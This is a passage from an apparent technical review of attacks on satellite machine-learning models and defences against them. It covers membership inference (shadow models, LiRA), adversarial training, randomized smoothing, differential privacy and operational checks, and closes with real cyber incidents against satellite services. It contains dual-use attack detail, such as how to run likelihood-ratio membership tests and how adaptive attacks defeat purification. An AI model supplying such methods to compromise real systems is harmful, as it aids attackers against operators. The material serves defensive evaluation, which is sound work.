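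Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). TPR is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and FPR is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. At an FPR of 0.1%, or one wrongly flagged non-member per 1,000, the loss-threshold attack had a TPR of 0%.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary attacks. One determines with certainty whether 0.1% of people were in the training data and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first gives an attacker reliable information about anyone. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. It has a similar weakness because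 it includes performance at false positive rates far too high for an attack to be useful.

### Shadow models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced shadow models, which the attacker trains to learn how a model treats members and non-members. The attack has five steps:

1. Collect data similar to the target's training data.
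2. Train several shadow models, each on a known part of it.
3. Give each shadow model some records that it trained on and some that it didn't, and label its outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train an attack model to tell the two kinds of output apart.
5. Query the target with the record in question and give its output to the attack model.

Shokri and colleagues tested this attack on models they had trained on 10,000 retail records through commercial services. Its median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's. But when Carlini and colleagues reran the attack on CIFAR-10, its true-positive rate was only 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack accounts for differences between classes but not between individual images, so it can still wrongly flag an easily classified image as training data.

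### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) judges each image by its own standard. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the image in question and half without it. For each model, the attacker converts the confidence p in the correct label to

φ = log(p / (1 − p))

This spreads out values near 1 and makes them follow roughly a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the "in" models, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the "out" models. The last step is to query the target model and calculate

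Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

where N is the height of each curve at the target's value of φ. The attacker flags the image if Λ is above a threshold.

Suppose the target gives a picture of an unusual ship a confidence of 0.99, so φ is 4.6. The "in" models average 5, the "out" models average 2, and both curves have a variance of 1. Λ is then about 27, so the observed value is much more likely if the target trained on the picture. A single loss threshold would give the same result for a picture of open sea with the same confidence, but for that picture the "in" models might average 5 and the "out" models 4.5. Λ is then about 0.9, so the observed value is almost no evidence either way.

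In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, LiRA reached a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% using 256 shadow models, but it weakened quickly with fewer than 64. A version that needs less computation trains only "out" models and measures how surprising the target model's confidence would be for a non-member. Its TPR was at most a fifth lower. This version worked just as well when the shadow models' training images did not overlap with the target model's, but less well when they came from a different source. An attacker on a satellite model would therefore probably want images from the same sensor.

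Unusual images are easier to identify as training data. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images from other sources to the training set and found that the gap between models trained with and without a given image was wider for these than for typical images. By the same logic, the only picture of a prototype aircraft in a training set is probably more exposed than one of many pictures of farmland.

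### A test on overhead images

In *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026) ran LiRA on the public datasets UC Merced (UCM) and AID. They set aside 70% of each dataset and made 32 random splits of it into members and non-members. They trained a ResNet18 classifier on the members from each split, then attacked each model using the other 31 as shadow models.

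The study compared central training with several kinds of federated learning, dividing the members equally among 10 participants for UCM and 20 for AID. FedAvg is the basic federated method. In local training, the participants share nothing. The federated and local results are averages over participants.

| Dataset and training | Classifier accuracy | LiRA's AUC | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
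| UCM, central | 97.1% | 0.785 | 8.71% |
| UCM, FedAvg | 87.3% | 0.695 | 7.55% |
| UCM, local | 79.1% | 0.565 | 5.71% |
| AID, central | 93.4% | 0.689 | 7.12% |
| AID, FedAvg | 84.4% | 0.600 | 6.30% |
| AID, local | 71.2% | 0.542 | 5.26% |

A simpler attack, which flags images as training data when the model's output is especially confident, had an AUC of 0.752 on the central UCM model, not far below LiRA's, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR was 0%.

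Duong and colleagues also tested FedFT, in which participants send only the average features of each class. On UCM, it reached 90.3% accuracy, higher than FedAvg, and transmitted about one four-thousandth as much data. The attack's AUC fell to 0.653 and its TPR to 6.53%. They conclude that communicating less can reduce leakage. The drop in AUC supports this better than the small drop in TPR.

The true-positive rates (TPRs) at a 0.1% false-positive rate depend on very few images. UCM has 2,100 images, and 70% of them, or 1,470, are divided into members and non-members. If half are non-members, 0.1% of them is less than one image. The threshold for a single model then depends entirely on its highest-scoring non-member, so one unusual image could change the TPR considerably. Averaging over 32 models helps, but they all draw on the same 1,470 images. For AID, 0.1% of the non-members is only three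 or four images.

LiRA's TPR also stays above 5% even where the AUC is close to chance. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.566 and a TPR of 0.52% for an attack on a set of CIFAR-10 models. Local training on UCM has almost the same AUC but a TPR 11 times as high. The difference could arise because the attack recognises a few overhead images very easily and the rest hardly at all. The small samples could also explain it.

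It is also surprising that local training leaks least, because each UCM participant had only about 74 training images, and small training sets usually make overfitting worse. Duong and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training images, so their results don't show whether these models overfitted. The experiment is good evidence that classifiers of overhead images can leak membership, but it gives only a rough estimate of the TPR at low FPR.

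### How many flags would be right?

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate scenes, and a developer trained a model on 100 of them. With the central UCM model's true positive rate of 8.71%, the attack correctly flags about 9 of the 100. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also wrongly flags about 10 of the other 9,900, so fewer than half of its flags are correct.

The share of flags that are right is called precision:

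precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the share of candidates that are members. In this example π is 1% and precision is 47%. If the developer had used half the candidates, precision would be 99%. If the developer had used only 10 of the 10,000, it would be 8%.

A flag with 47% precision is still useful to an attacker who can investigate further, because it raises the probability that the developer used the scene from 1% to 47%. The attacker learns very little from the absence of a flag, because the attack misses 91 of the 100 scenes the developer used. The probability for an unflagged scene falls only from 1% to about 0.9%.

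An attacker also has to choose the threshold without knowing which images are members. Jebreel and Sánchez used shadow models to choose theirs, as a real attacker would. In one set of CIFAR-10 models, they aimed for an FPR of 0.001% and got an average of 0.033%, and the rate varied greatly between models. In the 10,000-scene example, an actual FPR of 0.2% instead of 0.1% would reduce precision from 47% to 31%.

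Jebreel and Sánchez also measured how much the target model's training affects membership inference. Their baseline CIFAR-10 model was more overfitted than its accuracy suggested. It classified 99.9% of training images and 93.6% of test images correctly, but its average loss was 71 times as high on the test images. When 1% of candidates were members and the target FPR was 0.1%, LiRA's precision against this model was 51%. Stronger measures against overfitting reduced the loss ratio to 1.9 and precision to 22%. Combining those measures with pretraining on public photographs reduced them to 1.4 and 5%, and raised test accuracy to 97.0%.

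This is encouraging for satellite developers who start from public models, but Jebreel and Sánchez warn that the leakage can return when data is scarce, as labelled satellite images often are.

Retraining changes which images an attack flags as training data. In 12 training runs that differed only in their random starting points, LiRA flagged 18,132 CIFAR-10 images at least once at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but only 2,748 in every run. Ranking the images by their likelihood ratios gave more stable results than using a fixed threshold. This instability matters most to an operator who wants to find and protect the most exposed images before releasing a model, and less to an attacker, who has only one finished model to attack.

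### What would membership disclose?

Shokri and colleagues give a medical example in which membership itself is secret. If a model for treating a disease was trained on a patient's record, the patient probably has the disease. Finding that a satellite image was in the training data has no such direct implication, and what the attacker learns from it depends on how they got the image.

If the attacker bought the picture from a commercial archive, they already know that a satellite photographed the site. From a positive result, they would also learn that the developer chose the picture for training, and probably that someone labelled it. If a defence ministry's aircraft detector was trained on a picture of an obscure airfield, the ministry might be interested in that airfield. But the picture might also have come with thousands of others in a public dataset, or been included as an example of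 a place with no aircraft. If the picture was leaked and its origin is unknown, a positive result could help link it to the operator's archive.

An attacker might also learn how a training image was labelled. LiRA uses the model's confidence in a particular label, so the attacker could repeat the test with "warehouse" and "missile store". Carlini and colleagues found that deliberately mislabelled images were the easiest to detect, which suggests that an unexpected label might also make an image easier to detect. They did not test this way of recovering labels.

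Image owners can use the same attack to check whether someone trained a model on their images without permission. A precision of 47% would justify asking questions but not making an accusation.

### When scenes overlap

Suppose a developer cuts a large scene into tiles 256 pixels wide, starting a new tile every 128 pixels in each direction. Away from the edges, each point on the ground appears in four tiles. If an attacker cuts up the same scene but shifts the grid by 10 pixels in each direction, the new tiles share up to 92% of their area with a training tile. None of the new tiles is in the training set, but the model has trained on most of what they show.

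Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments provide the best available evidence on whether an attacker could detect that a model was trained on a scene by querying a different version of it. Querying a mirrored copy along with the original image raised LiRA's true-positive rate from 5.6% to 7.5%, and using 18 mirrored and shifted versions raised it to 8.4%. These results make such detection plausible but don't demonstrate it, because the target model had also trained on mirrored and shifted copies.

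Overlap makes test results harder to interpret. If the attack flags a tile next to a training tile, it has identified the right site even though that file wasn't in the training set. Overlap can also weaken LiRA, because an "out" shadow model may have trained on a neighbouring tile and respond much as an "in" model would. Duong and colleagues split their images at random and don't discuss overlap. A test of whether a model reveals which sites it was trained on would have to keep all images of a site on the same side of the split.

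An attacker interested in a site can combine results from several images of it. Suppose the attacker has 20 pictures of each site, and the developer trained on either all 20 or none. With a TPR of 8.71% and an FPR of 0.1%, the attack would flag at least two pictures for 53% of the sites in the training data but only 0.02% of the others. If 1% of the sites were in the training data, about 97% of the sites with at least two flagged pictures would be ones the developer used. This calculation assumes that errors on different pictures are independent. Pictures of one place look alike, so a site that causes one false flag is more likely to cause another, and the real precision would be lower.

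### Segmentation and pretrained models

Many satellite models label every pixel instead of the whole scene, a task called segmentation. These per-pixel predictions can give an attacker more information than a single label. Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked segmentation models using a single shadow model trained on separate images. Their best attacks were right 85.7% of the time on liver scans, 93.3% on images of polyps and 85.1% on street scenes.

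These are average accuracies on equal numbers of members and non-members, so they may overstate how well the attacks identify members. The training sets were also small, with 300 to 500 images. When Chobola and colleagues increased the liver training set from 500 to 900 images, the accuracy of their best attack on the liver model fell from 85.7% to 65.2%. When they trained on randomly placed crops, no attack exceeded 57% accuracy on any dataset, although the liver model became less accurate. Fixed satellite tiles would probably protect less than random crops, because the model trains on the same tiles repeatedly.

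Jebreel and Sánchez found that pretraining protects the images a developer adds later. But the images used for pretraining may leak too. *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) attacks image encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The attacker hides 75% of an image, reconstructs it with the encoder and a decoder trained for the purpose, and flags the image as pretraining data if the error is small. The attack was right 68% to 89% of the time, and larger encoders leaked more.

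The attacker needed the encoder's parameters, which developers often publish so that others can adapt the model. Li and colleagues trained the encoder for 500 rounds on small sets of everyday photographs, which encourages memorisation. They measured only average accuracy. An encoder trained for fewer rounds on millions of satellite images may leak much less. But an operator who pretrains an encoder on restricted images and publishes its parameters gives every user the access this attack requires.

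## Which defences work within a satellite's limits?

No single defence stops every attack. Adversarial training is the most suitable defence against evasion for a satellite because the extra computation takes place on the ground, but models trained this way still make many more errors when attacked than when not. Differential privacy provably limits membership inference but greatly reduces accuracy. Defending against painted scenes and tampered software mostly requires checks outside the model.

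A satellite has little power or computing capacity to spare, and its operator can't replace a worn-out chip. Lange and colleagues cite an estimate that the Jetson Nano, a small commercial computer, would last at most two years in low Earth orbit. Uploads are slow too. Sending a 10-megabyte model over an uplink that carries 64,000 bits a second would take about 21 minutes, longer than two ten-minute passes over a ground station.

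### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. At each training step, the developer computes adversarial examples against the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those examples. With five steps of PGD, each training step takes about six gradient calculations instead of one. The finished model runs as fast as a normally trained model of the same size.

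Suppose one pixel in the linear cloud detector is on average 0.01 brighter in cloudy images than in clear ones. Ordinary training gives it some weight because it helps slightly. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.02 can make it 0.01 darker in a cloudy image than in a typical clear one, so it becomes evidence for the wrong answer. Adversarial training therefore removes this pixel's weight but keeps the weight of a pixel that is 0.1 brighter in cloudy images. The detector becomes harder to fool but loses some real evidence, which is why hardened models are usually less accurate on unaltered images.

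*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this cost for 186 hardened models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each of three public sets of ordinary photographs.

| Dataset and attack budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
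|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Differences in design explain part of the gap to the best ordinary model. Hardened models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet compared with ordinary models of the same or similar design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. The 75.28% result is a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 on a weaker test.

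The leading models are far too large for most satellites. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports results for ResNet-18, a smaller network that is a more realistic guide. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 92.77% of unaltered images, 80.58% with an attack budget of 2/255 and 44.85% with 8/255. A larger network trained the same way scored only 2 to 5 percentage points higher at the largest budget, depending on the training settings.

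Results on remote-sensing data vary widely. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to label the ground cover in public hyperspectral images. On images of Pavia in Italy, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of S3ANet, a network designed to resist attack, from 99.08% to 97.49% without an attack, but raised it from 78.65% to 86.37% under 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. On images of Houston, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 92.50% accurate without an attack but only 27.52% accurate under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues' improvements raised these figures to 94.90% and 31.56%.

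On the Pavia images, the hardened model's remaining errors tended to fall into one class, with bare soil often labelled as meadow. Errors were not concentrated in this way on two optical datasets, EuroSAT and SAT-4. An operator should therefore check each class separately, because a good average can hide one class that is still easy to attack.

Hardened networks often have to be wider or deeper than ordinary ones, which makes them difficult to fit on a satellite. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) present a way to shrink hardened radar-image classifiers, and name small satellites as one possible platform. Their method repeatedly removes the part of the network whose removal saves the most computation relative to its importance, then tests the remaining network against a 20-step PGD attack. It stops when accuracy under attack has fallen by more than 5% of its original value.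 It then briefly retrains the network and stores most of its parameters in one byte each.

The resulting models were up to 18.3 times smaller. A reduction of that size would cut the 21-minute upload to just over a minute. On an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for a particular task, the models ran up to 6.4 times faster than on a graphics processor and were up to 33.2 times more energy-efficient. These are laboratory results on two public radar datasets, and nobody has shown that the method works in orbit.

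Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a model can overfit to one type of attack. Painting a deck changes its pixels by far more than 8/255, so a model trained against faint changes may still misread it. The developer would also have to include painted patterns in training.

### Guaranteeing an answer with random noise

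Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack may always exist. Randomised smoothing gives one by adding random noise to many copies of the image, running the classifier on each and returning the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the collection of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many of the answers.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. The formula, as it appears in *Position* (2025), is

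R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius R is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. No change with a total (ℓ2) size below 0.58 can alter the answer.

The attack on the cloud detector changed each of 10,000 pixels by 0.02, for a total size of √10,000 × 0.02 = 2.0. This is well outside the guarantee, so the answer could still be right but isn't guaranteed to be. A change of 0.58 spread evenly over the same image would move each pixel by only about 1.5 of 255 brightness levels. Turning a single pixel from black to white has a size of 1.0, so the guarantee doesn't cover paint either.

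Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 49% of ImageNet images correctly, with a guarantee that changes smaller than 0.5 would not alter the answer. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a change of 0.5 is about a third of one brightness level per value. The 62.12% in the table above is for changes many times larger, but it has no such guarantee.

The operator also has to estimate p₁ from a limited number of votes, and a small number of votes could all agree by luck. The next table shows the largest radius an operator can certify when every vote agrees, with noise of 0.25 and an accepted 0.1% chance of being wrong. The times assume a chip that runs the network 20 times a second.

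| Model runs | Lowest p₁ the votes support | Largest certified radius | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 | 5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 50 seconds |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 | 83 minutes |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs to certify each ImageNet image, which took 150 seconds on their computer. The same number of runs would take most of an orbit on the satellite in this example, and the radius would still be less than half the size of the attack. More noise would increase the radius, but reaching 2.0 with p₁ at 0.99 requires noise of 0.86, which is nearly the whole range from black to white, and few classifiers could still recognise the picture.

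*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time required as the main weakness of randomized smoothing. Smoothing might make sense on board a satellite for a rare and important decision, but not for sorting every image. A ground station could use it on a few disputed images.

### Cleaning the image and screening for attacks

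Input purification tries to remove the attacker's change before the model receives the image. A simple version rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), this raised a digit classifier's accuracy under PGD from 32.47% to 46.56%, compared with 98.63% on unaltered digits without the defence. The gain was almost the same from five random starts, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the adversarial examples were made for the undefended classifier, so the result is weak evidence of how well rounding would work against an attacker who plans for it.

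Rounding would hardly help the cloud detector. If its pixels are evenly spread in brightness and the defence rounds each to the nearest 0.1, an attack that darkens every pixel by 0.02 pushes about a fifth of them over a rounding boundary, lowering those by 0.1. The average change is still 0.02, so the attack lowers the score by about 2.0, as it would without rounding. Rounding probably works better on images of digits because most of their pixels are close to pure black or white, far from a boundary.

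Diffusion purification adds enough noise to an image to drown out the attacker's change, then restores the image with a network trained to remove noise. Yu and colleagues mention a version for remote sensing called UAD-RS. According to *Divide and Conquer* (2025), strong noise damages normal pixels, while weak noise gives too little protection. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) likewise argues that earlier methods destroy too much of the image's content. This could be a serious problem in satellite images, where a ship may fill only a few pixels and the network might remove it or invent one. Purification also requires extra runs of a second network, so it is better suited to computers on the ground.

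A detector flags suspected attacks without changing the image. Shigol and colleagues recommend small on-board autoencoders for this but did not test them. The pose-attack detector described earlier was over 99% accurate in simulation, but only on the kind of attack it was trained on. An alarm is useful only if the satellite has a safe response, such as keeping the image or stopping an approach.

### What a fair test requires

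Rounding pixel values can make a model look robust even though it is as easy to fool as before. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient-based attacks such as PGD fail. An adaptive attack avoids the problem by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. If a defence uses random changes, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them, as in Expectation Over Transformation.

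Adaptive attacks have broken much more elaborate defences, such as DiffPure, which became the standard form of diffusion purification for images. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), attackers calculated the gradient through the whole noise-removal process, one segment at a time to save memory.

Even a non-adaptive attack can expose a weak defence. Zhang and colleagues tested RSAT, an earlier form of adversarial training, on the hyperspectral images of Houston. Its accuracy was 95.84% without an attack but only 3.58% under AutoAttack, compared with 27.52% for standard adversarial training. RSAT was developed for optical and radar images, so this result doesn't show that it fails on those.

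In a fair test, the attacker knows the defence and calculates gradients through every part of it. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes such a test on industrial images. This adaptive attack usually reduced the detection score by 5 to 10 points more than ordinary PGD did, leaving scores of 67.1, 62.5 and 55.4 on three datasets. Random guessing would score 50.

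The tester should also use several kinds of attack, many steps and several starting points. If FGSM does more damage than PGD, or a larger budget does less damage than a smaller one, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons. The results should compare the defended model's accuracy without an attack to that of an ordinary model of the same design.

A satellite operator should test the compressed model that will fly, because storing each parameter in one byte can disrupt gradients, just as rounding pixels does. The tester can get around this by computing adversarial examples on the uncompressed version and running them on the compressed one. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested their radar classifiers with 20 steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack, so they may have overstated the classifiers' robustness.

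### Limiting what the training data reveals

Differential privacy puts a number on how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one image, let M be the training procedure, and let S be any set of models that training could produce. Then

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^η × P(M(D′) is in S) + failure probability

Researchers usually write the privacy parameter η as ε, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.

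The bound on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models for which the attacker's test would flag the image. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

TPR ≤ e^η × FPR + failure probability

With η = 1 and a negligible failure probability, an attack with an FPR of 0.1% can have a TPR of at most 2.72 × 0.1%, or 0.27%. The attack on the classifier of overhead images described earlier reached 8.71%. In the example with 10,000 candidate scenes, at most 2.7% of the attacker's flags would be correct, compared with 47% without this protection. The bound holds for every possible attack, including adaptive ones.

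The usual method calculates a separate gradient for each training image, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, adds them up and adds random noise to the total. If the limit is 1, an image of a unique ship can contribute only 1 even if its gradient has length 10, and noise larger than that hides whether the image was in the training data. The model still learns patterns shared by thousands of images, but it tends to learn least about rare objects, which may be the ones a satellite operator cares about most.

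*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a privacy parameter of 8. Bunzel lists 95.34% for a similar network with ordinary training, about 14 points higher. A parameter of 8 also guarantees very little privacy here, because e⁸ is about 2,981 and the resulting limit on an attack's true positive rate, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, exceeds 100%. Ruling out a true positive rate of 8.71% would require a parameter below about 4.5.

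Pretraining considerably reduces the accuracy lost to differential privacy. De and colleagues reached 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet with a privacy parameter of only 0.5 by starting from a model trained on a large outside collection of images. The privacy guarantee does not cover that collection, so a satellite developer could pretrain on public images and use differential privacy only when training on restricted ones.

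The guarantee normally covers one image at a time. If a developer has 20 overlapping pictures of a naval base, the parameter for the whole group is 20 times as large, and the bound becomes useless. To hide an interest in the base, the developer must treat all 20 as one record, which requires more noise or a greater loss of accuracy.

Differential privacy needs no extra computation on board if training happens on the ground. In federated learning between satellites, each satellite would have to clip its gradients and may have to add the noise itself. The noise would also limit gradient inversion, which the other defences described earlier only make harder.

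### Hiding the scores

An operator can give customers only the label and withhold the confidence score, which LiRA and score-based evasion attacks rely on. In experiments by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, a targeted attack needed more than 200 times as many queries when only the label was available.

Hiding scores doesn't prevent attacks that work from labels, such as decision-based attacks, model extraction and the crude membership test that checks whether the model is right. Transfer attacks don't use the target's output, and anyone who obtains the parameters can calculate the scores. Without scores, honest customers also can't tell which results to check. Reporting only "high", "medium" or "low" confidence is a reasonable compromise, but it reveals more information than a label alone.

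### Checks outside the model

Other measures limit what an attacker can reach or how much damage a wrong answer can do.

| Measure | Attack it can stop or expose | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with orbital physics | Evasion that causes impossible movements | Errors within the normal uncertainty |
| Second sensor | Evasion designed for one camera | Software that alters both readings |
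| Rule-based fallback | Harm from an attack that the system notices | Unnoticed attacks, and attacks on the rule |
| Samples of discarded images | Evasion that makes a filter delete clear images | Errors in pictures nobody checks |
| Signed model updates | Replacing or altering a model in transit | Poisoning before the operator signs |
| Query limits | Attacks that need many queries | Transfer attacks and single membership tests |

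In low Earth orbit, two spacecraft 10 metres apart and at rest relative to each other drift by at most about 0.2 metres in 100 seconds if neither fires its thrusters. If the camera data show a drift of 5 metres in that time, something is wrong, even if each frame was close enough to the last to pass the navigation filter. Checking the drift this way is less effective during a powered approach. If the thrusters change the speed by 1 metre per second, give or take 5%, that uncertainty alone could account for 5 metres after 100 seconds.

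A laser ranger could reduce the uncertainty, but it adds mass and uses power. For a cloud filter, the operator can use a weather satellite as the second sensor and check its data on the ground. Running a second network on the same camera avoids the need for another sensor, but the check is much less independent because a pattern that fools one network may fool the other.

Shigol and colleagues also recommend comparing on-board results with those computed on the ground. If both come from the same model, a painted ship will cause the same error in each. A difference between them would suggest damage to the on-board model or to the data in transit.

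One recommended defence is to keep simple rules as a fallback for routing, beam allocation and power management, so that no critical function depends on a single model. Rules need little computation, but an attacker may be able to exploit them too. In the JANUS simulation, a simple ranking rule was easier to manipulate than the learned schedulers. An attacker who can trigger false alarms could also force the satellite to use its fallback. For a docking spacecraft, the safest rule is probably to stop or back away, which uses time and fuel but avoids a collision.

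A random sample of discarded images will reveal a widespread fault but may miss an attack that targets images of one harbour. If the satellite keeps a random 1% of discarded images and wrongly discards ten pictures of the harbour, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The operator could instead download a thumbnail of every discarded image. Shrinking an image 16-fold in each direction leaves 1/256 of the data, so if the satellite discards two-thirds of its images, the thumbnails add only about 0.8% to the downlink. If the satellite also stores the originals until a person or program on the ground has checked the thumbnails, the operator can retrieve a wrongly discarded image at full resolution.

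The operator signs each model update with a secret key, and the satellite checks the signature before loading the model. An attacker at a rented ground station can then block the update but can't substitute another model without the key. A poisoned model will still pass the check if the operator signs it. Shigol and colleagues recommend keeping earlier versions so that the operator can restore one. The satellite should also require a signature on the restore command, or an attacker could reinstall an old model with a known weakness.

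Periodically rechecking the stored model also catches radiation damage. Lange and colleagues mention a data recorder on the OrbView-2 mission that had over 200 flipped bits a day.

How well query limits work depends on how many accounts an attacker can open. At 100 queries a day, the median attack that sees all the probabilities would take 116 days from one account but just over two days from 50. The label-only attack would take 74 years from one account and about 18 months from 50. Hiding the probabilities and limiting queries therefore work much better together than separately. Neither does much to prevent model extraction by a customer who has a legitimate reason to analyse thousands of images.

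## How serious are these attacks beside other threats to satellites?

In the most harmful documented attacks on satellite services, attackers broke into ground networks, wiped customers' modems and jammed radio signals. None of these attacks exploited machine learning, and there seems to be no public record of a hostile attack on a satellite's AI model. Such an attack adds most to the existing risk when the attacker can't break in but can change what the satellite observes, or when the model was trained on secret data.

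### What attackers have done so far

In February 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine, malicious software wiped thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network run by the US company Viasat. Viasat and several governments attributed the attack to Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Securing the Final Frontier* (2025). The World Economic Forum's *Why cyber resilience in space is essential for economic security* (2025) reports that the attack disrupted more than 40,000 terminals across Europe and impaired military and emergency communications. The attackers went through the ground network and didn't need to touch the satellite. Ron Bushar, a security executive at Google, says in Space4Peace's *The race to defend satellites from cyberattacks* that the attackers had spent about six to eight months planning to target the modems.

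*Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025* (Poirier, 2026) reports 407 cyber operations, found by searching hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. The space sector includes manufacturers, suppliers and service companies, so the count can include operations that didn't involve a satellite. Hackers exaggerate and victims often keep quiet, so the true number could be lower or higher.

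Wars account for part of the activity. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) reports more than 67 operations during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel. If Poirier's total includes them, that war produced about a sixth of the year's operations. The article also identifies at least 25 more between 28 February and 30 April 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and says this is probably an undercount.

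Criminal ransomware groups also targeted roughly 25 space organisations in 2024, according to a report cited by Mayer Brown from Space ISAC, through which space companies share threat information. Kratos' *Threat Briefing Year in Review 2026 Space Threat Assessment* says that in January 2026 researchers found dozens of aerospace and defence organisations whose cloud passwords or keys had leaked through data-stealing malware. A stolen password is an ordinary security problem, but a thief could also use it to poison a model if it opens an archive of training images.

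The dataset from Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues' *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) now covers more than 200 publicly reported incidents from 1962 to 2026. That is fewer than Poirier counts for a single year, partly because the dataset includes only incidents connected to a satellite or its services and merges repeated events. For example, false navigation signals that affect many flights over one region in the same period count as one incident. Peled and colleagues find that break-ins to ground systems and interference with satellite navigation have both become more common. In 2025, thirteen EU states complained to the European Commission that Russian jamming was disrupting navigation by aircraft and ships, according to German UDS's *When Moonraker suddenly feels real*.

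### Has anyone attacked a satellite's AI model?

Peled and colleagues call attacks on machine learning "emerging and prospective" threats and distinguish them from confirmed kinds of incident. A criminal who writes a phishing email with a language model is using AI as a tool, not attacking a satellite's model. Ordinary jamming isn't an attack on the model either, even if the satellite has a learned anti-jamming controller.

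The closest known case is the attack that developers reproduced on KOMPSAT-5's deployed telemetry detector. It arguably qualifies for Peled and colleagues' dataset, which accepts experiments on operational satellite services. But it was research and shows only that the weakness was real.

The lack of hostile cases is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Just over 80 of the incidents in the dataset date from 2019 or later, when satellites had begun to carry modern AI. Even if 3% of all incidents were attacks on models, a random sample of 80 would contain none about 9% of the time. Investigators may also fail to recognise such an attack. For example, an operator who loses ten pictures of a harbour because of a painted pattern may blame cloud. Accounts of past incidents are also scattered across the media and omit many details, as Ear, Castanon Remy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Characterizing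 Cyber Attacks against Space Infrastructures with Missing Data*.

There have also been few models to attack, since most satellite uses of machine learning are still in simulation or testing. The record is therefore a good guide to past threats, but it does little to predict what satellite operators will face once more satellites act on a model's output.

### Scoring the risk without incidents

Shigol and colleagues had no incidents to count, so they estimated the risk with FRAME, a general method for scoring attacks on machine learning. FRAME first uses a questionnaire guided by a language model to establish what the system does and where it runs. It then matches each type of attack to the conditions the attack needs and the harm it could do, and takes likely success rates from published experiments. It combines these into a score, using a formula from a separate paper, and ranks the attacks.

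Shigol and colleagues added research on satellites to FRAME's collection of experiments. They also added weights for how easily an attacker could reach a model:

| What the weight depends on | Weights |
|---|---|
| Location | User segment 1.0, ground 0.7, payload 0.4, bus 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low 1.0, medium 0.8, geostationary 0.7 |
| Operator | Private or research 0.8, commercial 0.5, government 0.2 |

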